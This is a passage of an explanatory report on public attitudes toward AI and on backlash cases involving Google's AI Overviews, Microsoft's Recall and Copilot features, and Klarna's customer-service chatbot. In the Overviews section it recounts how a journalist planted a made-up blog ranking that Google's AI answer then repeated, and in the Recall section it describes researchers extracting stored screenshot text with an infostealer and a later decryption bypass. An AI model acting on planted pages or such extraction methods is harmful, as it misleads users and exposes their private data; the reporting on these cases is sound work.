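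Global figures are more favorable still. The share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59%, according to the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025. In the same survey, 52% said these products made them nervous. Stanford HAI reports the most optimism in Southeast Asia and less in North America and Europe, so a worldwide average is a poor guide to American opinion. The survey also took place a year before American opinion worsened. Opinion in the United States was improving at the time too, as Gallup's figure for harm fell between 2023 and 2025.

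Pew's 2024 surveys found that 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The experts may be the unusual group, so a company whose staff mostly share their view could easily mistake ordinary customers for a small, vocal minority.

The argument that the backlash comes from a vocal minority is more convincing about action than about opinion. People can be more concerned than excited about AI without acting on it, and a pollster can't tell from that answer whether someone would cancel a subscription, vote on the issue or join a protest.

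### How people come to use AI more and like it less

Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44% to 55%. These could mostly be different people, because the March 2026 figures require only 6% of Americans to be in both groups.

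Many Americans use AI despite distrusting it. Seventy-six percent trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least 27% have used it for research and have this little trust in it. This can be reasonable, since a doubtful answer can still be useful if it is quick to check or the question doesn't matter much.

People can also find a tool useful themselves but dislike what happens when everyone has it, as drivers do with cars and traffic. Someone might like getting help with a cover letter but regret that employers now receive hundreds of polished ones. That would fit YouGov's finding that people are more pessimistic about the economy than about themselves.

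Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more often very excited, at 12% against 3%. Perhaps people who follow the subject have stronger feelings about it in both directions.

Gallup's surveys suggest that better tools may not do much to reduce opposition to AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. The share who think AI does more harm than good barely moved, from 40% to 39%. Quinnipiac asked whom people would want to read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Three percent chose AI alone, 14% a human alone, and 81% both. Some of the 81%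 may just want a second opinion, but greater accuracy alone wouldn't persuade most people to have AI read their scans without a human.

### Workers who go without

Employees can object more directly by not using the tools. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports on Gallup's survey of 23,717 employed adults from February 4 to 19, 2026. Gallup asked those who had AI tools available but didn't use them why they didn't, and they could evidently give more than one reason.

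The most common reason, given by 46%, was that they preferred to keep working the way they do now. About four in ten cited ethical opposition, worries about data privacy or doubts that AI could help with their work. About a quarter had tried AI at work and not found it helpful, and two in ten didn't feel prepared to use it well. Fear of losing a job was a less common reason, though 18% of all workers thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025.

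Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own slides because "it took me time to hone up my skill", so a better slide generator wouldn't necessarily change her mind. Elizabeth Bloch, a Louisiana lawyer, likes ChatGPT for drafting diplomatic letters but found that AI made things up when she used it for legal research. A more reliable research tool might persuade her to use it.

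A more dramatic figure came from WalkMe, a company owned by the software firm SAP. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, wrote that roughly eight in ten enterprise workers were avoiding or actively rejecting AI. He added the 54% of workers who had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand at least once in the past 30 days to the 33% who hadn't used AI at all in that time. Knowles (2026), in *Workers bypass AI as trust gap widens, WalkMe warns*, also reported both percentages.

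Only the 33% are plausibly rejecting AI, since the 54% includes anyone who gave up on a tool even once in a month. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) reports that over half of workers use AI at least weekly and one in four use it daily. Adding the 54% and the 33% assumes they are separate groups, which would leave only 13% of workers. At least 37% of all workers would then have to be weekly users whom Lichtenberg counted as avoiding or rejecting AI. WalkMe's report is also vague about what people abandoned, since it mostly refers to "enterprise tools" in general.

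WalkMe sells software that helps employees use other software, so it benefits if executives believe their staff aren't using the software the company bought. An independent agency surveyed 2,050 employees and 1,700 senior leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 staff in 14 countries. The answers may be sound, but WalkMe chose the questions with the agency and wrote the interpretation, in which it blames poor adoption and says the technology works.

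WalkMe found that 61% of executives trusted AI for complex work, while 9% of workers trusted it for high-impact work. Forty-five percent of workers had used unapproved AI tools in the past 30 days, and 36% had put confidential company, customer or employee data into such tools.

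## Google's AI Overviews in search

Google puts AI Overviews above the ordinary links in its search results, which makes them harder to ignore than many AI tools at work. Each Overview is a short AI-written summary with links to web pages that should support it. Google says Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported in June.

### How Google makes an Overview

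Google shows Overviews for only some searches, and a search's wording strongly affects whether one appears. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026 and found Overviews on 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches.

To make an Overview, Google finds relevant pages with its ordinary ranking systems. A customized version of its Gemini model then writes a summary and attaches links, according to Google.

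Errors can enter at either stage. Google sometimes finds bad pages, including some that people planted. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post ranking himself the best hot dog eater among tech journalists, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI answer put him at the top of its own list. The New York Times reported this in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

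The model can also misstate what good pages say. In the same article, a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame returned a link to the Hall's own list, which includes Ma, but the Overview above it stated that there was no record of his induction. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, searched for the date of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, the Overview stated that there were no credible reports of it, just above a Daily Mail headline about the death.

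### Glue on pizza

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on May 14, 2024, and within days users were sharing absurd answers. Fortune (2024) collected several. One recommended running with scissors as exercise that would "improve your pores", and another praised rocks as a dietary source of minerals. The most famous suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on.

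Google explained the errors later that month in *AI Overviews: About last week*. Hardly anyone had ever searched for how many rocks to eat, so there was almost nothing serious on the web about it, which search engineers call a "data void". The Overview summarized a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. Google added that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

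Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical searches, limited the use of satire and user posts, stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of search where they weren't helping, and tightened the rules for health. Fortune reported that the glue answer was still appearing in mid-June, though Google may have fixed many others by then.

It is hard to tell from outside Google whether the 2024 changes lasted, but there are some hints in the 2026 data. Xu and colleagues found that 14% of the links in Overviews went to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 50% of the links on the same first pages of results. Google appears to be trying to keep such material out, but it hasn't done so completely, since Facebook and Reddit were still the second and fourth most-cited sources in the Times' investigation.

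Google's account partly supports OpenAI's argument for releasing AI early. Before the launch, Google had testers try to make the feature fail, ran samples of typical searches, and tried it on a share of real traffic. None of these tests caught the advice to put glue on pizza, and Google wrote that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". But the launch was a poor example of releasing in steps, since anyone in the country could be shown the feature and nobody could turn it off.

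Google said that AI Overviews broke its content policies in fewer than one in every 7 million unique searches that showed one. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, not errors such as a wrong date, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy.

### Nine right answers in ten

The Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the accuracy of AI Overviews using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

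Oumi also checked whether the links supported the answers. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Software took a screenshot of each Overview and collected the passages its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the answer with the known correct answer, and HallOumi++, a model Oumi built for the purpose, judged whether the passages supported each claim. Oumi could do this for 1,609 of the Gemini 3 Overviews. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. So 57% of the correct answers weren't fully supported.

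The Times reported that this problem had grown, with ungrounded answers rising from 37% to 56% of correct ones. Webb's breakdown shows that these percentages are shares of all answers, correct or not, to the 158 questions that Oumi could score in both rounds. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to about 60%. A rise that big is unlikely to be chance, but with so few questions, the true increase as a share of all answers could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 30 points.

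Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about 3%. This is a reasonable reply, although a three-point difference would equal a third of the errors Oumi found.

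The complaint that SimpleQA is unlike ordinary searching seems stronger, since most people aren't looking up obscure dates, and Overviews may well do better on easier questions. But Oumi graded only the answer to the question, so an Overview that got the date right and added two false details would still count as correct.

Other critics objected to having one AI grade another. Oumi had people check a small sample of the verdicts, and on 25 accurate Overviews, HallOumi made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Comparing an answer with a known date is much easier than deciding whether a passage supports a claim, so the 91% figure is probably more reliable than the 39%. Oumi sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it has a reason to want people to worry about unsupported answers.

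Google's own tests suggest that search makes Gemini much more accurate. Without search, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time. These results may already be out of date, because Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported the Overviews, not whether the Overviews were true. They used a much larger and more varied set of searches than Oumi's.

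The study's software collected Google's trending searches every day for 40 days, searched Google for them, and saved each Overview along with the pages it cited. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1, split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page that the Overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The cited pages support it | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the *Sinners* screenplay |
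| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the source describes a flyby) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

Xu and colleagues count the last three rows, 11.0% of claims, as unsupported. They sometimes combine the last two rows and report that 4.1% of claims conflict with a source, but only 2.7% flatly contradict one.

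Two people, one of them an author, rechecked 100 of the verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. The other two were too favorable to Google. The 11% is probably too high, though, because the software didn't read social media posts or videos. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the rate, because forecasts had changed by the time the software read the pages.

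The sample is skewed toward sports, which made up half of the trending searches. Health claims had the best support of any topic, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?*, an October 2026 study of medical Overviews, is a better source on health. It identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 of them against a source, because Google had attached no citation to some and the software couldn't retrieve the cited pages for others. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

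Oumi found that a third of claims were unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Much of the gap may come from what each team counted as the source. Oumi used only the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page, so Oumi would have counted a fact further down the same page as unsupported. Oumi's questions were also harder.

The two studies' results look more alike when counted by Overview instead of by claim. A typical Overview in Xu and colleagues' data has 12 claims, so even a low error rate per claim adds up, and 58% of the Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Google's critics can quote that figure and its defenders the 89%, though both describe the same answers.

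### Why answers got more accurate and less grounded

An answer can match its sources and still be inaccurate. The advice to eat rocks summarized a real page that recommended it, but the advice was wrong. This is why Google could say in 2024 that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" in the same week that their answers embarrassed the company.

An answer can also be correct without being fully supported by its source. Suppose one model reads a museum's web page and gives the year the museum opened. A stronger model gives the year and adds the architect's name, which it learned in training and which isn't on the page. The second answer is correct and more informative, but not fully grounded in the page. As models learn more, they may add more details like this, so accuracy could rise while grounding falls.

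Nobody has shown that this is what happened between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Webb suggests another possibility, that models which work through a problem before answering tend to hallucinate more. Google may also give its model text without linking to it, in which case some claims have sources that readers can't see.

Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked the Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Readers who click through to check an answer need grounding to tell whether it is true, but many readers never click and rely on accuracy alone.

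### Millions of errors an hour

The Times estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate is based on a 9% error rate across more than 5 trillion searches a year. That is about 571 million searches an hour, or about 51 million wrong answers. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to 10% and got 57 million.

This would be right only if every search produced an Overview and people searched for the kinds of things in SimpleQA. In March 2025, 18% of searches produced one, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two assumptions. The 2% error rate in the last row is made up, to show what would happen if Overviews did much better on everyday searches.

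| Searches that show an Overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 18% (Pew Research Center, 2025) | 9% | 9.2 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues, 2026) | 9% | 7.0 million |
| 18% | 2% | 2.1 million |

"Millions of errors an hour" therefore still holds, but "tens of millions" probably doesn't, unless Overviews have become far more common. They may have, since Pew's figure is from early 2025 and the 2026 figure comes from trending searches, which are often just a name or two words and seldom produce an Overview.

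A large total of wrong answers also sounds worse than it is. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that the scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate. But the scale applies to correct answers too, and at 91% accuracy there are about ten of them for each wrong one. It would be more useful to know how often people ended up with wrong information when they had only links. Xu and colleagues come closest to an answer, using a published credibility score for news sites. The pages that Overviews cite scored higher on average than the first page of results as a whole but slightly lower than the top three links, so people who used to click on the first result may not have gained much.

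A wrong opening date for a museum rarely hurts anyone, but other false answers in AI Overviews have led to a court ruling in Munich and a lawsuit by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac.

### No off switch

Users can't turn Overviews off. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says they are a core feature of Search, like the knowledge panels that show basic facts about a person or place, and warns that they "can and will make mistakes". 9to5Google (2024) reported the same policy on launch day, along with a new "Web" filter that shows only links. People have to select the filter after they search, so it removes an Overview they have already been shown.

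The comparison with knowledge panels is somewhat weak, since a panel mostly displays stored facts, while an Overview is newly written text that can differ from one search to the next. Still, companies routinely decide what goes on their own pages, and most don't let users turn off individual parts.

The argument grew much louder in November 2026, when Google told schools that they would lose Google Search altogether if they didn't want Overviews, as Carrillo (2026) reported in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* Senator Bernie Sanders called this "extortion". Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI features would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers. Tangermann (2026) criticized Google's position in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, arguing that an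 AI-free version would be trivial to build.

Google says AI can't be separated from Search, but users can already separate them for individual searches with the Web filter. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) reports that Los Angeles schools then removed the AI from Search for their students over a weekend. Merod (2026) found in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that opposition was growing among district leaders and policymakers by December 1. Some of these schools might object to even a perfectly accurate Overview, because they want students to find and weigh the sources themselves.

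### Who still clicks

Very few people click the links meant to let them check an Overview. In Pew's data, users clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They also stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without one.

Summaries may not have caused all of that difference, since Google shows them more often for questions, which a single sentence can sometimes answer. But a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and that users were no more satisfied. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, disputed the general picture in August 2025, writing that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that the quality of those clicks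 had improved, Engadget reported. Overviews could reduce clicks per search while total clicks stay stable if people now search more.

Publishers often lose ad revenue when they lose a click. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages Overviews cite carry advertising. Until this year, a site could stay out of Overviews only by using settings that also restricted how it appeared in ordinary search results, which few publishers could afford.

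On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, a rule the CMA described as a world first. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results and let them opt out of having their content used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. It has until early March 2027 to comply and must publish progress reports. The CMA could impose these requirements because it had given Google "strategic market status", a legal label for companies with entrenched market power that doesn't imply wrongdoing.

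The same day, Google began testing a switch that lets site owners opt out of its AI search features, InternetUA reported. Sites that opt out get no visits from those features, but their ordinary search rankings don't change. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

A publisher may not benefit from using the switch. If one newspaper opts out, Google can summarize another newspaper's report of the same event, and readers still get their answer without clicking. The one that opted out would lose the few visits that Overviews send and get little in return. If most newspapers opted out together, Google would have much less to summarize and more reason to pay, which is the bargaining power the CMA had in mind. But each publisher would then be tempted to opt back in and collect the visits its rivals had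 given up. Some publishers can't opt out because new deals with Google rule it out, according to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*.

Overviews could also get worse if publishers opt out, because the sites most likely to leave are the ones that pay reporters. Answers would then draw on weaker pages, and the CMA's order does not require Google to let users turn Overviews off.

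## Copilot in Windows 11

Microsoft added AI to Windows 11, a product people were already using, much as Google did with AI Overviews. Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. By early 2026 the company had added Copilot or other AI features to the file manager, the photo viewer and Notepad, a plain text editor that has come with Windows since the 1980s. It removed some of them later that year, so Windows is a useful test of how far complaints can reverse a rollout.

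### Recall and its readable database

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models on the device. One of their main selling points was Recall, planned for release on June 18. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, and software on the PC extracts the text and stores it in a searchable database. A user who vaguely remembers a slide from last month can find it by describing it.

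Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, got Recall running before its release and found that it kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary file in the user's own folder (*Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, 2024). Microsoft had stressed that the data was encrypted and never left the PC. But the encryption mainly helped if somebody stole the computer, because once a user logs in, Windows decrypts files for any program that person runs, including malware.

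Criminals use programs called infostealers to copy saved passwords from infected PCs. Beaumont tried one on his own machine. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the program had stolen the Recall data. Several days of Recall data took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of someone's reading in seconds. The database also kept messages after the user had deleted them, and Recall did not filter out financial information. Microsoft called the feature optional, but it was on unless the buyer clicked through the setup options to disable it.

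On June 7, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that searching it would require Windows Hello, which recognizes a face or fingerprint. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search database, which more or less confirmed Beaumont's main point. Six days later, the company dropped the June 18 release and promised Recall first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows.

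Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes Recall's redesign. The feature encrypts all the data it stores and searches that data only inside an isolated area of memory, which even someone with administrator rights can't read. Users unlock this area for a limited time with Windows Hello. A filter, on by default, tries to leave out passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers. Users can also remove Recall.

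Insiders got to try the new version that November. Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers* reported that PCs managed by an organization would not include it by default. The general release began on April 25, 2025, ten months late and still with a "preview" label. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) claimed that Recall could cut the time needed to find a PowerPoint file by up to 70%. That figure comes from tests Microsoft paid for, which compared Recall with searching by hand on a Windows 10 PC.

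Recall still drew criticism after the redesign. In March 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah sent Microsoft a tool that extracts Recall's contents after the protected area has decrypted them. "The vault door is titanium," he wrote, but "the wall next to it is drywall." According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft closed the case on April 3 because it considered this behavior part of Recall's documented design.

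Microsoft has a point, since Hagenah's tool has to run as the logged-in user, and Microsoft's 2024 description of Recall warned that the parts outside the protected area are untrusted. But the same description promised to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, and the tool seems to do roughly that. Recall is still much safer than it was, because an attacker now has to find someone who turned it on and wait for them to unlock it, whereas Beaumont could copy the original database at any time.

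### Copilot buttons and the "agentic" post

Recall needed a Copilot+ PC, and by Microsoft's count these made up only 15% of premium laptops sold in the US in the last quarter of 2024. Microsoft also put Copilot into ordinary apps, where far more people would see it. Photos and the screenshot app Snipping Tool each had an "Ask Copilot" button. Notepad had a Copilot menu that could rewrite, summarize or generate text. The setting for these tools is on by default, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Writing Tools in Notepad app for Windows 11*.

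Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025) introduced an agent in the Settings app that can change a setting when the user describes what they want. In September 2025, Microsoft added Copilot options to the right-click menu for files in File Explorer, the Windows file manager. These could summarize a document, answer questions about it, or compare several, but only for files stored in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service. Microsoft also planned to let people share AI summaries of their files from January 2026. It enabled this by default for everyone with a Copilot license, so their employers' IT staff didn't have to set it up.

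In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", one in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. The replies were overwhelmingly hostile. Davuluri later answered that the comments he had read focused on things like reliability, performance and ease of use. The nickname "Microslop" spread on social media in early 2026, after Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, urged people to get past arguing about "slop", the usual insult for low-quality AI output.

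### Complaints about AI and complaints about bugs

Davuluri's reading of the comments was convenient for Microsoft because it moved the subject away from AI, but it was also partly right. TheWinCentral's *Microsoft's new promise* (2026) lists four criticisms of Windows 11 over the previous year, only one of which is about AI: frequent bugs and inconsistent updates, slowness on mid-range PCs, an unreliable File Explorer, and too many features, especially AI ones.

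Microsoft responded to all of them on March 20, 2026, in *Our commitment to Windows quality*, which Davuluri signed. He promised a Windows that uses less memory, opens File Explorer faster, crashes less often and usually restarts only once a month for updates. Users would be able to pause updates for as long as they needed and shut down without installing them. On AI, he wrote that Microsoft was "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets (a panel of news and weather) and Notepad. This was one of seven immediate changes he listed. The first was letting people move the taskbar, which he described as one of the most common requests.

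Davuluri had made similar assurances several times since the start of the year. Ars Technica's *Microsoft keeps insisting that it's deeply committed to the quality of Windows* (2026) compared him to a chef who keeps coming out of the kitchen to tell diners how much he cares about the food.

Complaints about unwanted Copilot features, such as those in Notepad, need different fixes from complaints about faults such as printer problems, but the two reinforce each other. Someone waiting for File Explorer to open might reasonably ask why Microsoft spent time adding Copilot to its menu, but Microsoft hasn't published anything that would show whether its AI work took engineers away from repairs.

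Some people also suspect that AI is making Windows itself worse. TechRadar's *'This is how Linux goes mainstream'* reported that in October 2026 a Microsoft executive said AI had helped the Windows design team "accelerate significantly" and that designers were now contributing code fixes. Angry users again responded with "Microslop". They weren't being made to use an AI feature, so an off switch wouldn't have satisfied them. They presumably expected worse software or disliked the use of AI on principle.

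### What Microsoft removed and what it renamed

The table shows what had happened to each of the main Copilot features by late 2026.

| Part of Windows | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snipping Tool | "Ask Copilot" button disappeared | Removed |
| Photos | "Ask Copilot" button disappeared | Removed |
| Notepad | Copilot icon became "Writing Tools" | Renamed |
| Widgets | Quieter default settings | No Copilot removal announced |
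| File Explorer's right-click menu | One "Ask Copilot" option replaces several Copilot actions | Merged, and open to more people |
| Taskbar search box | Microsoft stopped a test of "Ask Copilot" | Paused before general release |

Microsoft announced the clearest removals, in Snipping Tool and Photos, on May 1 in its *Windows quality update* (2026). It presented the Notepad change as a clearer label. The new name describes the menu's purpose better, but the tools behind it are the same. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11* (2026) called the renaming "a bit misleading". Microsoft also moved Notepad's AI off switch from a heading that mentioned AI to one called "Advanced features", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft finally begins removing Copilot from Notepad on Windows 11*. This will probably make the switch harder to find.

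A change to File Explorer made Copilot available to more people, although TechRadar reported it as Windows cutting back on AI. Microsoft planned to start retiring the separate Copilot actions from the right-click menu in mid-November. According to Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026), those actions worked only for paying Copilot Premium users and only on files synced with OneDrive. The single option that replaces them also works for users of the basic version and on files stored only on the PC. If a file isn't already in OneDrive, Copilot uploads a copy there.

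Microsoft had been testing a Copilot box on the taskbar that people could choose in place of the normal Windows search. Only a small group, mostly business customers, ever had it. In August Microsoft said it was "temporarily disabling" the box to update it and take account of feedback, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature*. Microsoft didn't explain what the feedback was.

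In an October update, Microsoft also gave people more choice over the Copilot key, a dedicated key on many newer keyboards (Huculak, 2026, *Windows 11's latest Patch Tuesday update lands on October 13*). Meanwhile, it was merging its consumer and workplace Copilot apps into one. *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) describes the new assistant as the core of Microsoft's long-term AI strategy. Although Windows has fewer Copilot buttons than it did at the start of 2026, Copilot is at least as important to Microsoft as it was then.

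### How much of this the critics achieved

Microsoft changed Recall mostly because of its critics. It changed course within days of Beaumont's post, cited "a clear signal" from feedback, and fixed much of what he had complained about. It may have moved so quickly because it had a lot to lose on security in particular. That same month, Nadella had told all staff to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, and Beaumont quoted this back at him. Beaumont could also show the flaw on a working PC, which made his complaint much harder to dismiss than a dislike of AI.

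Microsoft's reason for removing the Copilot buttons is less clear. The company attributes the change to feedback, and the timing fits, since the quality post came four months after the hostile replies to Davuluri. But Microsoft is also merging its Copilot apps, which gives it a separate reason to simplify how people open them. It's also possible that hardly anyone clicked the buttons, and if many people resented them, Microsoft lost almost nothing by removing them. Microsoft knows how many people clicked them, but the progress reports it published in May and July don't give a figure.

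Removing a button is also quick. The changes to Snipping Tool, Photos and Notepad reached ordinary users through app updates within weeks. Most of the work on speed and reliability was still limited to Insiders at the end of July, when Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) promised a wider rollout from the fall. So the early removals aren't good evidence that Microsoft considered AI the more serious complaint.

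The closest Microsoft came to showing demand for these features was a survey finding that as many as 76% of consumers use AI to get help with hard tasks. Microsoft paid for the survey, which was conducted online with 1,000 Americans aged 13 and over. Even if the figure is accurate, people who use AI for hard tasks may not want it in Notepad.

### How a default reaches people who never chose it

Many people never change their computer's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults largely determines how many people have a feature. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 million of a billion Windows users would like a new AI feature, 700 million would rather not have it, and one in ten people in each group would change the setting to get what they prefer. Then 930 million people would have the feature if it were on by default, and 30 million would have it if it were off.

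If Microsoft ships the feature switched off, 30 million people turn it on. If it ships the feature switched on, 70 million people turn it off and 930 million keep it, including 630 million who don't want it. Microsoft could then report 930 million people with the feature, almost entirely because of the default it chose.

There is a real argument for turning features on by default, because in the first case 270 million people who would have liked the feature never get it. Spell-checking is a good default because most people want it and a wrong suggestion does little harm. Recall was a bad candidate on both counts. Beaumont thought that only a tiny part of the Windows audience, such as overloaded managers, needed it, and people who left it on by accident could have had a record of everything they had read stolen.

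Microsoft now discusses defaults openly. In the company's May 1 update, the head of the Windows Insider Program asked which defaults are right for "over a billion users" and applied the question to Widgets, which will open and send notifications less often. Microsoft sets different rules for its AI features depending on how much trouble they have caused. On a work PC, an administrator can block Recall but can't turn on its screenshots for an employee, so both employer and employee must agree to its use. Notepad's writing tools are still on by default, but users can turn them off, unlike Google's AI Overviews.

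## AI customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Customers who contact a company for help usually can't switch off its AI tools, and the staff who answer them have even less say. Customer service was an obvious early use for language models because customers ask many of the same questions, companies have already written down most of the answers, and each conversation with a person costs money. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, installed a chatbot to answer typed questions, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, installed a "voice bot" to answer phone calls. Both later admitted mistakes, but Klarna changed much less than the headlines suggested, and the bank backed down only after its staff objected that calls were rising.

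### Klarna's first month

Klarna mainly offers "buy now, pay later" plans, short loans that let shoppers pay in installments. Hogg (2024) reported in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Sam Altman he wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". Klarna first gave its customer service agents an AI helper that sped up their work, much like the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. In early 2024 it launched an assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, that talks to customers directly.

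On February 27, Klarna (2024) announced its AI assistant's first-month results. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. They resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Customers could still choose to talk to a person.

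Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the assistant that year and found it "underwhelming", according to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. It recited Klarna's help documents word for word and soon passed him to a person, so he described it as a filter in front of customer support, though he praised it for not hallucinating. These observations are probably related, because a chatbot that sticks to the help pages can't easily invent a refund policy, but it also can't do much for a customer whose problem isn't covered there.

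Klarna had stopped recruiting in October 2023, except for engineers, and was shrinking by not replacing people who left. The freeze covered Klarna's own employees. Its customer service agents worked for outside suppliers, Siemiatkowski explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*.

### How to turn chats into agents

Companies calculate a figure like "700 agents" by dividing the number of conversations a program handles by the number a full-time person would handle. Klarna's announcement did not include the second number, but 2.3 million conversations divided by 700 agents is about 3,300 per agent per month, or one every three minutes over 160 working hours.

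An agent who spent 11 minutes on each customer, one at a time, would handle fewer than a third as many. Klarna's agents may have handled several chats at once, as chat agents often do, or customers may have spent much of the 11 minutes waiting. Or Klarna may have assumed that many of the assistant's conversations would have taken a person very little time.

Klarna's staffing figures give some support to this last explanation. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company usually needed 3,000 agents and now needed a little more than 2,000. Going by the figure of 700, the assistant replaced less than a quarter of the agents, though it took two-thirds of the chats. Some of those agents may have answered phone calls or emails instead of chats. Still, the assistant probably got most of the short, easy questions, while people handled the slow ones.

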